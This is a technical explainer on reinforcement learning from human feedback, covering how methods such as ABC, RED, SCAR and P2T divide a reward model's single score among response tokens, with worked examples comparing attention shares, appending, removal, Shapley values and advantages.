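# Splitting a reward model's score across tokens without retraining the reward model

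## How a reward model scores a response, and why one score is hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which responses are better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between responses and train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the responses people prefer. In the last step, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model the policy during this step, the general reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions.

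The reward model gives one number for a whole response. But the policy writes the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the number doesn't show which of several hundred choices raised or lowered it. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to divide the number among the tokens using only the reward model they already have.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which Lambert says also includes instruction training and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, for example in mathematics or coding. Learned reward models are still used where a program can't check the answer. The last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, combines rewards from program checks and learned reward models.

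### From preferences to a single number

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the version of RLHF that most later work follows. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

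The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such pairs to scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to minimise

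$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which pushes the two scores apart in the right direction, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

This loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt changes nothing, even if the constant differs between prompts. The score therefore has no natural zero. A score of 0.8 is neither good nor bad in itself, and it is not obvious what 10% of it would mean. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero by shifting their reward model so that the contractors' demonstration answers scored zero on average.

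The reward model is usually a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, with a different output layer. For every token in the prompt and response it computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that depends on that token and on everything before it. A language model would use these vectors to predict the next token. In a reward model, a small linear layer (the "head") takes the hidden state $h_T$ of the last token and returns one number:

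$$r(x,y) = w^\top h_T + b.$$

The network also computes hidden states for all the earlier tokens, but standard training never applies the head to them, so the loss does not directly train the head to produce sensible scores at those positions.

The score is also a noisy measure of what people want. The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four fifths of their labellers. The models predicted the remaining labellers' preferences 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers whose data they were trained on. These errors remain however the score is divided among tokens.

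### Writing a response as a series of decisions

We can describe text generation as a reinforcement learning problem in two ways. One, called a bandit problem, treats the policy's complete response to a prompt as a single action, after which the episode ends. The other treats each token as an action, and methods for splitting a score across tokens need this finer description.

- The state $s_t$ is the prompt together with the text so far, $(x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$.
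- The action is the next token, $y_t$.
- The transition appends that token to the text. It involves no chance: all the randomness lies in the policy's choice.
- The policy $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model's probability for each possible next token.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the state with a five-slot window in which "brown" is the latest word. The state is the whole window, with the earlier words in their places and the remaining slots blank, because the next choice depends on the earlier words as well as on "brown".

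The reward model scores only the finished response, so the usual arrangement gives the entire score to the last token $y_T$:

$$r^{\text{RM}}_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T,\\ r(x,y) & t = T.\end{cases}$$

A terminal reward gives the whole score to the last token of the response. In an example from *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), a model is asked whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. It responds that he was, and the response scores 0.8. The end-of-text marker gets the full 0.8, and the word "Yes", which answers the question, gets zero.

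Developers add a second term at each token to keep the policy from drifting too far from its starting point. Without it the policy tends to find text that scores well through flaws in the reward model. The term compares the policy with a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$r_t = r^{\text{RM}}_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

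The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own choices, equals the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this difference. Every token therefore receives some reward even in the usual setup. But the KL penalty only restrains the policy and, as Chan and colleagues point out, contains no information about how to raise the reward model's score.

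### Turning rewards into updates

A policy-gradient algorithm, the kind that RLHF normally uses, changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

A positive $A_t$ makes the token more likely in that position and a negative one makes it less likely. Ideally $A_t$ is the advantage, which is how much better the expected outcome is after choosing this token than before. Nobody can observe the advantage directly, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate it.

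The simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, uses the response's total reward for every token in it. If a response contains one false claim and forty good sentences, the tokens in all of them get the same reward. The errors average out over enough samples, because good sentences also appear in responses without the false claim, but this may take a great many samples. This is the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as responses get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) puts typical RLHF responses at about 500 tokens and says the reasoning traces of recent models can reach 30,000 or more. He also notes that one shared advantage works reasonably well for single responses, so splitting the score has to improve on a method that already works. RLHF results support him. Using only the terminal reward and the KL penalty, Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 and produced a model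 whose outputs people preferred to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm they used, estimates a separate advantage for each token. It trains a critic alongside the policy: a value model $V(s_t)$ that predicts the reward still to come from each point in the response. The critic's predictions yield an error at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

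where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards, which RLHF normally sets to 1 (no discount). Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) then adds up the errors from the current token onwards:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the estimate gives to later steps. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is the immediate reward plus the change in the critic's prediction, so any error in that change carries over in full. At $\lambda = 1$ (and $\gamma = 1$), the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the total reward from step $t$ onward minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate depends much less on the critic, but it varies with everything that happens later in the response.

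If we ignore the KL penalty, the terminal reward makes $r_t$ zero for every token but the last, so each earlier $\delta_t$ is only a change in the critic's prediction. The score enters only the final error, and it reaches a token $k$ places earlier with weight $\lambda^k$. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $k = 100$, the weight is about 0.6%. The training signal for early tokens therefore comes mostly from the critic, which must first learn what to predict. Zhang describes training an accurate critic for language models as notoriously difficult. To give their critic a head start, Ouyang and colleagues initialised it with the reward model's weights.

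PPO also limits the size of each update. If $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

so that a token gains nothing further once its probability has moved by more than the fraction $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction. The whole set-up needs four models in memory: policy, reference model, reward model and critic.

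Two popular alternatives leave out the critic. They sample a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, score each one, and judge every response against the others. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts from each score $R_i$ the average of the other scores:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j.$$

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the average of the whole group and, in its original form, divides by the group's standard deviation:

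$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. RLOO gives them advantages of about −2.7, −1.3, 0 and 4, while GRPO gives about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage. Leaving out the critic saves memory and effort, but it also removes the only component in PPO that distinguishes between tokens. A reward for each token fits into PPO as the $r_t$ in the formula for $\delta_t$, but RLOO and GRPO have no obvious place for it, so somebody has to choose one.

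### Reward redistribution

Reward redistribution replaces the terminal reward with a reward $\tilde{r}_t$ for each token, derived from the same score. A redistribution is sum-preserving if the token rewards add up to the original score, or to that score minus a constant that the prompt fixes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde{r}_t = r(x,y) - c(x).$$

The constant $c(x)$ does not affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, because it is the same for all of them, and the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine it. The condition constrains the sum of the token scores but not how the score is divided among tokens. For a 500-token response, giving each token 1/500 of the score is sum-preserving, and so is giving the whole score to the third token.

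The idea comes from work on games and simulated tasks. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, studied problems in which an agent acts for a long time and collects its reward at the end. They concluded that the best possible split gives each action a reward equal to the change in expected return that comes with it, where the return is the total reward of an episode. The expected future reward after each action is then zero, so the agent can learn an action's value by averaging the rewards that directly follow it.

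Nobody knows the expected return in advance, so RUDDER has to learn to predict it. The method trains a separate network on completed episodes, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence item by item and carries a memory along. This network learns to predict the final return at every time step. If $g_t$ is its prediction after step $t$, the action at that step receives

$$\tilde{r}_t = g_t - g_{t-1}.$$

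RUDDER rewards each action with the resulting change in the network's predicted return, so a decisive action gets a large share and one that leaves the prediction unchanged gets nothing. Because the network's predictions are imperfect, RUDDER adds the difference between the actual return and the sum of these rewards at the end, so the total equals the actual return.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered other ways to extract contributions from the network, including integrated gradients, which trace a prediction back to its inputs. They preferred differences between predictions because the gradient-based approach uses information from later in the sequence and tends to produce rewards with high variance. On three artificial tasks with long delays, RUDDER learned far faster than the established methods. Across 52 Atari video games, it learned faster than a PPO baseline on 32 and more slowly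 on 20, with the clearest gains in games where the reward comes late. They acknowledged that the LSTM takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences, and may introduce spurious rewards.

Most later methods kept the extra model. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several that learn a reward for every step by requiring the rewards to add up to the observed return, and one that spreads the return evenly across steps. Chan and colleagues observe that nearly all earlier approaches to credit assignment train an additional predictor, which makes them much more complicated.

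In RLHF that predictor already exists. A video game's return comes from rules that the agent's designers may be unable to inspect, so RUDDER has to approximate them with a network. In RLHF the return comes from a network, the reward model, and developers who run it themselves can inspect it, feed it unfinished or altered text, and compute its gradients. Four methods use this access. ABC uses the reward model's attention weights, RED uses its scores on unfinished responses, SCAR uses its scores when parts of a response are missing, and P2T uses its gradients. They collect no new labels, do not change the reward model's weights, and train no additional reward model, unlike approaches in which people mark individual passages or developers train a new model to score steps or tokens. The four methods may still run the existing reward model more often than usual, and PPO may still train its critic.

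Splitting the score without retraining the reward model has a weakness that RUDDER did not have. RUDDER's LSTM was trained to predict the return at every step, so the change between two steps compared predictions it had been trained to make. Standard training uses only finished responses, so a reward model isn't trained to score partial ones.

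## What it can mean for a token to deserve part of the score

Even if a reward model could score any fragment of text sensibly, developers would still have to decide what counts as a fair division of the score. With the same reward model and the same two-word response, one standard in use can reward a word that another penalises.

### Six standards and one response

A user asks whether a film is worth seeing, and the policy responds "not bad". Treat each word as one token, and suppose the reward model gives these invented scores:

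| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty response) | 0 |
| "not" | −0.2 |
| "bad" | −2.0 |
| "not bad" | 1.0 |

In the third row, "bad" stays in the second position and a blank replaces "not". The example treats "not" alone and "not" followed by a blank as the same text, although a real reward model may score them differently. We write $v(S)$ for the score of the response when only the tokens in the set $S$ are in place, so $v(\{\text{bad}\}) = -2.0$.

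The simplest standard gives every token an equal share, $r(x,y)/T$, which is 0.5 for each word. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this split as a baseline called Uniform.

Splitting the score by the reward model's attention gives token $t$ the reward $\alpha_t\, r(x,y)$, where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight the model places on the token when it computes the score. Chan and colleagues rescale the weights so that they add up to one over the response. If the score is 1 and the weights are 0.4 for "not" and 0.6 for "bad", the rewards are 0.4 and 0.6. Chan and colleagues reason that a token more relevant to the prediction should get proportionally more of the reward. But attention weights can't be negative, as Cao and colleagues object, so no token in a response with a positive score can receive a penalty.

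The appending rule, which Li and colleagues use in RED, gives each token the change in score when it joins the text so far:

$$\tilde r_t = r(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

"Not" gets $-0.2 - 0 = -0.2$, and "bad" gets $1.0 - (-0.2) = 1.2$. In the sum of the rewards, every intermediate prefix score is added once and subtracted once. The total is therefore the score of the full response minus the score of the empty one, so the rule is sum-preserving.

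Removal starts from the finished response. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, the paper that introduced P2T, define a token's influence as

$$I_t = r(x,y) - r(x, y_{t \leftarrow \varnothing}),$$

where $y_{t \leftarrow \varnothing}$ is the response with a meaningless filler token in position $t$. A positive value means that the token raised the score. "Not" gets $1.0 - (-2.0) = 3.0$ and "bad" gets $1.0 - (-0.2) = 1.2$. These add up to 4.2, over four times the score, so anyone who wants a sum-preserving split has to rescale them. P2T uses only the size of each influence, as a weight.

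The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how groups divide what they earn together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it with players who join a group one at a time in random order. Each player's value is the average amount that the player adds on joining. For tokens this gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\subseteq\, \{1,\dots,T\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(T-|S|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

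The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the tokens in $S$ come before token $i$. Two words have only two orders. If "not" joins first, it adds −0.2 and "bad" then adds 1.2. If "bad" joins first, it adds −2.0 and "not" then adds 3.0. The averages are

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \frac{-0.2 + 3.0}{2} = 1.4, \qquad \phi_{\text{bad}} = \frac{1.2 - 2.0}{2} = -0.4.$$

They add up to 1.0. The sixth standard, the advantage, depends on what else the policy might have written, so these four scores alone aren't enough to compute it.

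### Why the standards disagree on sign

On their own the two words score −0.2 and −2.0, a total of −2.2, yet together they score 1.0. The difference of 3.2 belongs to the combination:

$$v(\{\text{not},\text{bad}\}) - v(\{\text{not}\}) - v(\{\text{bad}\}) + v(\varnothing) = 1.0 + 0.2 + 2.0 + 0 = 3.2.$$

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018), which applies the Shapley value to explain model predictions, also uses "not" to show that scoring a feature alone ignores its interactions. Appending, removal and the Shapley value all start from each word's own score and differ only in how they divide the 3.2.

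| Standard | "not" | "bad" | Sum | Who gets the 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | ignores it |
| Attention share | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | ignores it |
| Appending | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | the later word |
| Removal | 3.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 | both words, in full |
| Shapley value | 1.4 | −0.4 | 1.0 | half each |

"Bad" starts at −2.0. Adding the full 3.2 raises it to 1.2, while adding half raises it only to −0.4. "Not" starts at −0.2 and stays there if the later word gets the full 3.2. More accurate scores wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the example already assumes that we know all four scores exactly.

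Removal assigns too much credit in total because each word is necessary for the 3.2 and so gets all of it. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case of a group that earns 1 when complete and nothing if anyone is missing. Removing any member loses the full 1, so the members' credits add up to more than the group earned. When words repeat, removal can assign too little. Suppose a response consists of "great" written twice and scores 1.0, and that a single "great" in either place also scores 1.0. Removing either copy doesn't change the score, so both get zero. The appending rule gives the first copy 1.0 and the second nothing, while the Shapley value gives each copy 0.5.

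One could also leave the 3.2 undivided and credit it to the pair. *Faith-Shap* (2022) studies such attributions and notes that the usual axioms, once extended to interactions, no longer determine a unique attribution. A policy-gradient update would need a number for each token, so one would still have to divide the pair's credit.

Some standards also depend on the reward model's zero point, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. If we subtract 4 from every score, "not bad" scores −3.0. The equal shares fall to −1.5 each and the attention shares to −1.2 and −1.8, so the word with the most attention goes from the largest reward to the largest penalty. Appending and removal give the same rewards as before because they use only differences between scores. The Shapley values are also unchanged if the empty response's score also falls by 4. Cao and colleagues instead define $v(\varnothing)$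 as zero, which makes the Shapley values −0.6 and −2.4 and changes the sign of the value for "not".

### Explaining a text and judging a choice

Removal and the Shapley value are meant to show which parts of a fixed text account for its score, while the advantage is meant to show which of the policy's choices improved the expected outcome.

The answers can differ because a policy reacts to what it has already written. Removing "not" leaves "bad", which scores −2.0, but a policy that had opened with another word would probably not have continued with "bad", so −2.0 is a poor guess at what would have happened. Zhang argues that a claim about credit has to name the alternative to the actual choice and the rule by which the text continues afterwards, because changing either one changes the quantity being measured. He therefore warns against merging predictive value and causal contribution into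 a single number called "credit". Removal compares a word with a blank and holds the later words fixed, while the advantage compares it with the policy's usual choices at that point and lets the policy continue from there.

To write the advantage as a formula, let $V^\pi(s_t)$ be the average final score when the policy $\pi$ completes the text from state $s_t$, ignoring the KL penalty:

$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y) \mid s_t\big].$$

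Because choosing token $y_t$ always leads to the same next state, $s_{t+1}$, the advantage is

$$A_t = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t).$$

Now suppose that the prefix score equals the expected final score under the current policy for every prefix, including the empty one: $r(x, y_{\le t}) = V^\pi(s_{t+1})$. Substituting this into the appending rule gives

$$r(x,y_{\le t}) - r(x,y_{\le t-1}) = V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t) = A_t.$$

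The appending rule yields exactly the advantage if and only if every prefix's score equals the expected score of the finished response given that prefix. The condition is necessary because a finished response's score and expected score are the same number. If the last token's reward equals its advantage, the prefix score just before it must also equal the expected score, and the same argument applies to each earlier token in turn.

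The example meets the condition with a suitable policy. Suppose that after "not" the policy writes "bad" half the time, for a score of 1.0, and "good" half the time, for a score of −1.4. The expected score after "not" is then −0.2, which equals the prefix score of "not". Suppose also that the policy opens with "not" half the time and that its other openings lead to an average score of 0.2. The expected score before the first word is then $0.5 \times (-0.2) + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0$. The advantages are therefore −0.2 for "not" and 1.2 for "bad", the same values the appending rule gives.

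Training changes the advantages. If the policy learns to follow "not" with "bad" nine times out of ten, the expected score after "not" rises to $0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times (-1.4) = 0.76$, and the expected score at the start rises to 0.48. "Not" now has an advantage of $0.76 - 0.48 = 0.28$, and "bad" has one of $1.0 - 0.76 = 0.24$. "Not" has become a good choice because the policy now usually follows it with "bad". The reward model's weights haven't changed, so the appending rule still gives −0.2 and 1.2. Token scores from a fixed reward model can therefore match the advantages at one stage of training and differ from them later.

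Where the match is imperfect, we can write the prefix score as $V^\pi(s_{t+1}) + e_t$, with $e_t$ for the error. The appending rule then gives

$$\tilde r_t = A_t + e_t - e_{t-1}.$$

An error that stays constant from one prefix to the next cancels, but a sudden change in the error appears in full as a false reward or penalty. The error must return to zero at the last token, so any error in the prefix just before it distorts the last token's reward.

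There is no general reason to expect a preference-trained reward model's score for a prefix to be close to the expected final score. The model may score the prefix "not" as a complete, useless answer, while the expected score depends on how the policy would continue. Some models learn to predict the expected score. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the score after each reasoning step as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the steps so far, and trains the model on sampled continuations. One can check an ordinary reward model similarly, by letting the policy finish a prefix many times and comparing the average final score with the prefix score.

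*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that advantages are the right rewards for individual reasoning steps. A model may need trivial or repetitive steps to find a correct answer, and a reward for each step's correctness or relevance would not reflect how they help. The paper also argues that it is best to measure this progress under a different policy from the one in training, so using the advantage still requires choosing a policy to compute it under. RUDDER's best possible split, the change in expected return, is the advantage under the current policy. The advantages in a response add up to its score minus the expected score for the prompt, so the split is sum-preserving as long as the policy stays the same.

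### The Shapley axioms and text

Cao and colleagues call the Shapley value principled because it is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the value of the whole group.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Linearity:** if we add two games together, each player's share is the sum of the shares from the two games.
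- **Null player:** a player who never changes any group's value gets nothing.

These make a good standard for tokens only if they suit text and the values of the groups have a sensible meaning. In Shapley's economic models, $v(S)$ is the amount that a group can guarantee itself whatever everyone else does. In text, a group might be a blank followed by "bad", which the policy didn't write, and a reward model trained on finished responses has probably seen little text like it. Cao and colleagues say that $v(S)$ would ideally be the expected reward when the units in $S$ are fixed and the policy fills in the rest. Under that definition, the score of a prefix would be its expected reward. The Shapley value still wouldn't equal the advantage, because it would also average over orders in which later words come before earlier ones.

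Efficiency is clearly useful in training because it keeps the total reward tied to the original score. It is more doubtful as a principle of explanation. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that there is no reason for importance to add up when features interact, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) says that requiring it to do so may distort the result. Tokens in text normally interact, and the Shapley value divides the effect of an interaction equally among the tokens involved. In Shapley's own example, a landlord owns a field and the peasants own none. With a single peasant, neither can produce a crop alone, so each gets half. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives a model in which each of $d$ features gets $1/d$ of the output, regardless of the feature's own value.

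The null player axiom is hard to object to, and equal shares violate it. But the axiom rarely applies, because it covers only tokens that change no fragment's score at all, and in a large network almost any token, even a comma, will change some score slightly. A word can still earn credit from fragments even if removing it from the finished response would leave the score unchanged, as each copy of "great" did.

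Developers sometimes train with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. If they add the two scores, linearity lets them split each score separately and add the results. Appending and removal are also linear, so linearity is no reason to prefer the Shapley value to them. It also doesn't help developers who combine scores in another way, such as by taking the lower one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* quotes game theorists who call the related additivity axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others, because the sum of two games often has no particular meaning.

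Symmetry fits text worst. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) calls averaging over all orders reasonable where the players have no natural order, but a policy generates its tokens in one order. It generated the second "great" with the first already in its context, so the two tokens could well deserve different rewards even though they contribute identically to the finished text.

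*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) recounts a theorem by Weber about dropping the symmetry axiom. The theorem keeps the other three axioms and adds the condition that no player gets a negative share if larger groups never earn less. The divisions that meet these requirements are exactly those that average each player's added value over some probability distribution on orders. The Shapley value gives every order the same probability, while the appending rule puts all the probability on the order of writing. With the empty response at zero, the appending rule therefore satisfies the other three axioms and fails only symmetry. It is also a special case of Faigle and Kern's version of the Shapley value, which *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) describes as a value for games in which some players can join only after others. In this case, each word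 can join only after all the words before it, so only one order is possible.

These averages are taken over the orders in which words can be added, but each word keeps its place in the sentence. Game theorists have also studied groups whose value depends on how their members are arranged, as *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) describes. Applying that approach to text would require scoring "bad not", a response that the policy never gave.

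Symmetry is much easier to defend for units larger than tokens. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) divides credit among the items in a list of suggestions, where the order doesn't matter to the user. If three travel destinations rate 5, 4 and 3 and the list earns the rating of its best item, the Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. The paper avoids splitting credit among tokens because the result would depend on the tokens' order.

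### Rewards that depend on later words

A prefix-only reward depends on nothing written after the token. A retrospective reward comes from the finished response, so later tokens can change it. Let the policy continue "not" with "good" instead of "bad". "Not good" scores −1.4 as before, and suppose that "good" alone scores 1.6 and that the attention weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6. The reward for the word "not" is then:

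| Standard | in "not bad" | in "not good" | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 0.5 | −0.7 | retrospective |
| Attention share | 0.4 | −0.56 | retrospective |
| Removal | 3.0 | −3.0 | retrospective |
| Shapley value | 1.4 | −1.6 | retrospective |
| Appending | −0.2 | −0.2 | prefix-only |
| Advantage (first policy) | −0.2 | −0.2 | prefix-only |

Li and colleagues' formula uses only the text up to the current token, although they write that their rewards depend on the complete sequence. The ordinary terminal reward also depends only on the text up to the token where it is given, since nothing follows the last token.

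A retrospective reward is a reasonable way to explain a finished text, since "not" improves one of these responses and spoils the other. But the policy was in the same state each time it chose "not", and both endings were still possible. The difference between 1.4 and −1.6 comes from its next choice. A retrospective split gives "not" part of the credit or blame for that later choice, which adds noise and can mislead training.

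## Splitting the score by the reward model's attention weights

A transformer reward model computes attention weights whenever it scores a response. In 2024, Chan and colleagues introduced Attention Based Credit (ABC), which uses these weights to divide the score across the response's tokens. They describe an earlier method, SECRET, that trains a second model to predict the sign of the reward and uses that model's attention to assign credit.

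### From attention weights to token rewards

Attention moves information between positions in a text. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads working in parallel. At position $t$, a head computes a query vector $q_t$. For each position $i$ up to $t$, it also computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The weight on position $i$ depends on how closely the query matches the key:

$$a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

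where $d$ is the number of entries in each key vector. The head's output is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_i a_{t,i}\,v_i$. This normalisation, called softmax, makes every weight positive and makes the weights add up to one.

ABC turns the weights into rewards in five steps:

1. Run the reward model on the prompt and the finished response. Keep the score and the last layer's attention weights at the final position, where the model computes the score.
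2. Average these weights over the layer's $H$ heads. This gives $\bar a_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} a^{(h)}_t$ for each response token $t$.
3. Discard the weights on the prompt and rescale the rest so that they add up to one: $\alpha_t = \bar a_t / \sum_{j=1}^{T} \bar a_j$.
4. Multiply each $\alpha_t$ by the score.
5. Mix the result with the terminal reward, using a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1:

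$$\tilde r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t\, r(x,y) + (1-\beta)\, r^{\text{RM}}_t.$$

Suppose the averaged weights for "not bad" are 0.10 on "not", 0.15 on "bad" and 0.75 on the prompt. Rescaling the two words' weights to sum to 1 gives 0.4 and 0.6, as in the earlier example, so the two words share the whole score even though three quarters of the attention went to the prompt. With a score of 1.0 and $\beta = 0.5$, "not" gets 0.2 and "bad" gets $0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8$, because "bad" is the last token and also receives half the terminal reward.

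The rewards add up to the original score for every $\beta$. Chan and colleagues first present the method without $\beta$, adding the attention shares to the full terminal reward, which doubles the total. On their film-review task, the policy's reward rose steadily as they increased $\beta$ to 1, the one value their proof about the optimal policy doesn't cover.

They chose the last layer because they considered it the most relevant to the prediction, and they left open whether particular heads or layers would work better.

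### Using the policy's attention instead

Chan and colleagues also tested two variants that take the weights from the policy. ABC-D uses a weighted average of the policy's attention during generation. ABC-D2 uses only the policy's attention when it predicts the final token. Chan and colleagues expected these variants to do worse than ABC because the policy's attention helps it predict words and has no direct connection with the score. They hoped that a capable language model would at least give less weight to prepositions and filler words.

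On film reviews, both variants earned slightly more reward than equal shares and about as much as the terminal reward. ABC earned more than any of them, which suggests that the reward model's attention weights contain some information about the score beyond a general preference for content words. The comparison covers only one task and a small model, GPT-2.

### What a weight leaves out

ABC assumes that the tokens with the most attention contributed most to the score. A simplified reward model shows what else matters. Give it a single attention head whose output goes straight to the layer that computes the score, and ignore the prompt and the constant $b$. The score is then

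$$r = w^\top \sum_i \alpha_i v_i = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w^\top v_i).$$

A token's contribution is its weight multiplied by $w^\top v_i$, the effect of its value vector on the score, which can be positive or negative. ABC instead multiplies the weight by the total score. Suppose the weights are 0.4 and 0.6 as before, and the effects are 4 for "not" and −1 for "bad". The contributions are 1.6 and −0.6, for a total of 1.0. ABC's rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so "bad" gets the larger reward even though it lowered the score.

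ABC gives every token's reward the same sign as the total, so it treats good and bad passages alike if they attract the same attention. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it's less of a problem because a response with both kinds of passage should score close to zero and have little influence on training. However, the scale's zero is arbitrary, so a mixed response could just as well score 3. Chan and colleagues also suggest that DeepLIFT, an attribution method that can detect negative contributions, might give more informative rewards, though it needs much more computation.

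PPO can compensate for part of this. It compares the rewards with the critic's prediction, so a positive reward that is smaller than expected can still make a token less likely. The order of the rewards is harder to correct. In a response with a positive score, tokens with less attention get smaller rewards, so a harmful word that receives a lot of attention gets a larger reward than a neutral word that receives little.

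Using only the last layer's attention weights also leaves out how earlier layers moved information between positions. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so by the last layer, the final position may already hold most of the information that determines the score. The last layer's weights don't show where that information came from. The other positions have also taken in information from the words before them, so if the final position attends strongly to "story" in "a moving story", it may be picking up information about "moving". Cao and colleagues make this objection to ABC, pointing out that much of the processing behind a score takes place in intermediate layers.

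### Credit for a full stop

Cao and colleagues give an example in which the policy completes a film review that begins "While some scenes were". It writes that the scenes were "disturbing to sit through" but contributed to a "deeply powerful and moving story". ABC gives almost none of the score to the early words and a large share to the final full stop. It doesn't penalize the complaint about disturbing scenes. Their own method, SCAR, gives 4.0 to "moving" and 0.8 to the full stop. They chose this one sentence to illustrate SCAR's advantages, so it doesn't show how often ABC does this. A split that puts most of the score on the last few tokens is also close to the usual terminal reward, so it would do little additional harm but add little information.

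The full stop might attract attention because earlier layers have gathered information about the sentence there. In that case the weight reflects relevant information, but ABC credits the full stop instead of the tokens the information came from. Alternatively, the full stop might be an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention despite having little meaning. Softmax weights must add up to one, so a head still assigns weight when no token is useful. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax forces sinks to form in one type of task, where a model must keep a default output until a trigger appears. When the experimenters replaced softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to add up to one, the sinks disappeared.

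The most common sink is the first token of the text. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces it to three interacting components in GPT-2, the model family Chan and colleagues used for their film-review reward model. Disrupting any one of these components weakened, moved or removed the sink. ABC avoids this sink because the first token belongs to the prompt, and step 3 discards the prompt's weights.

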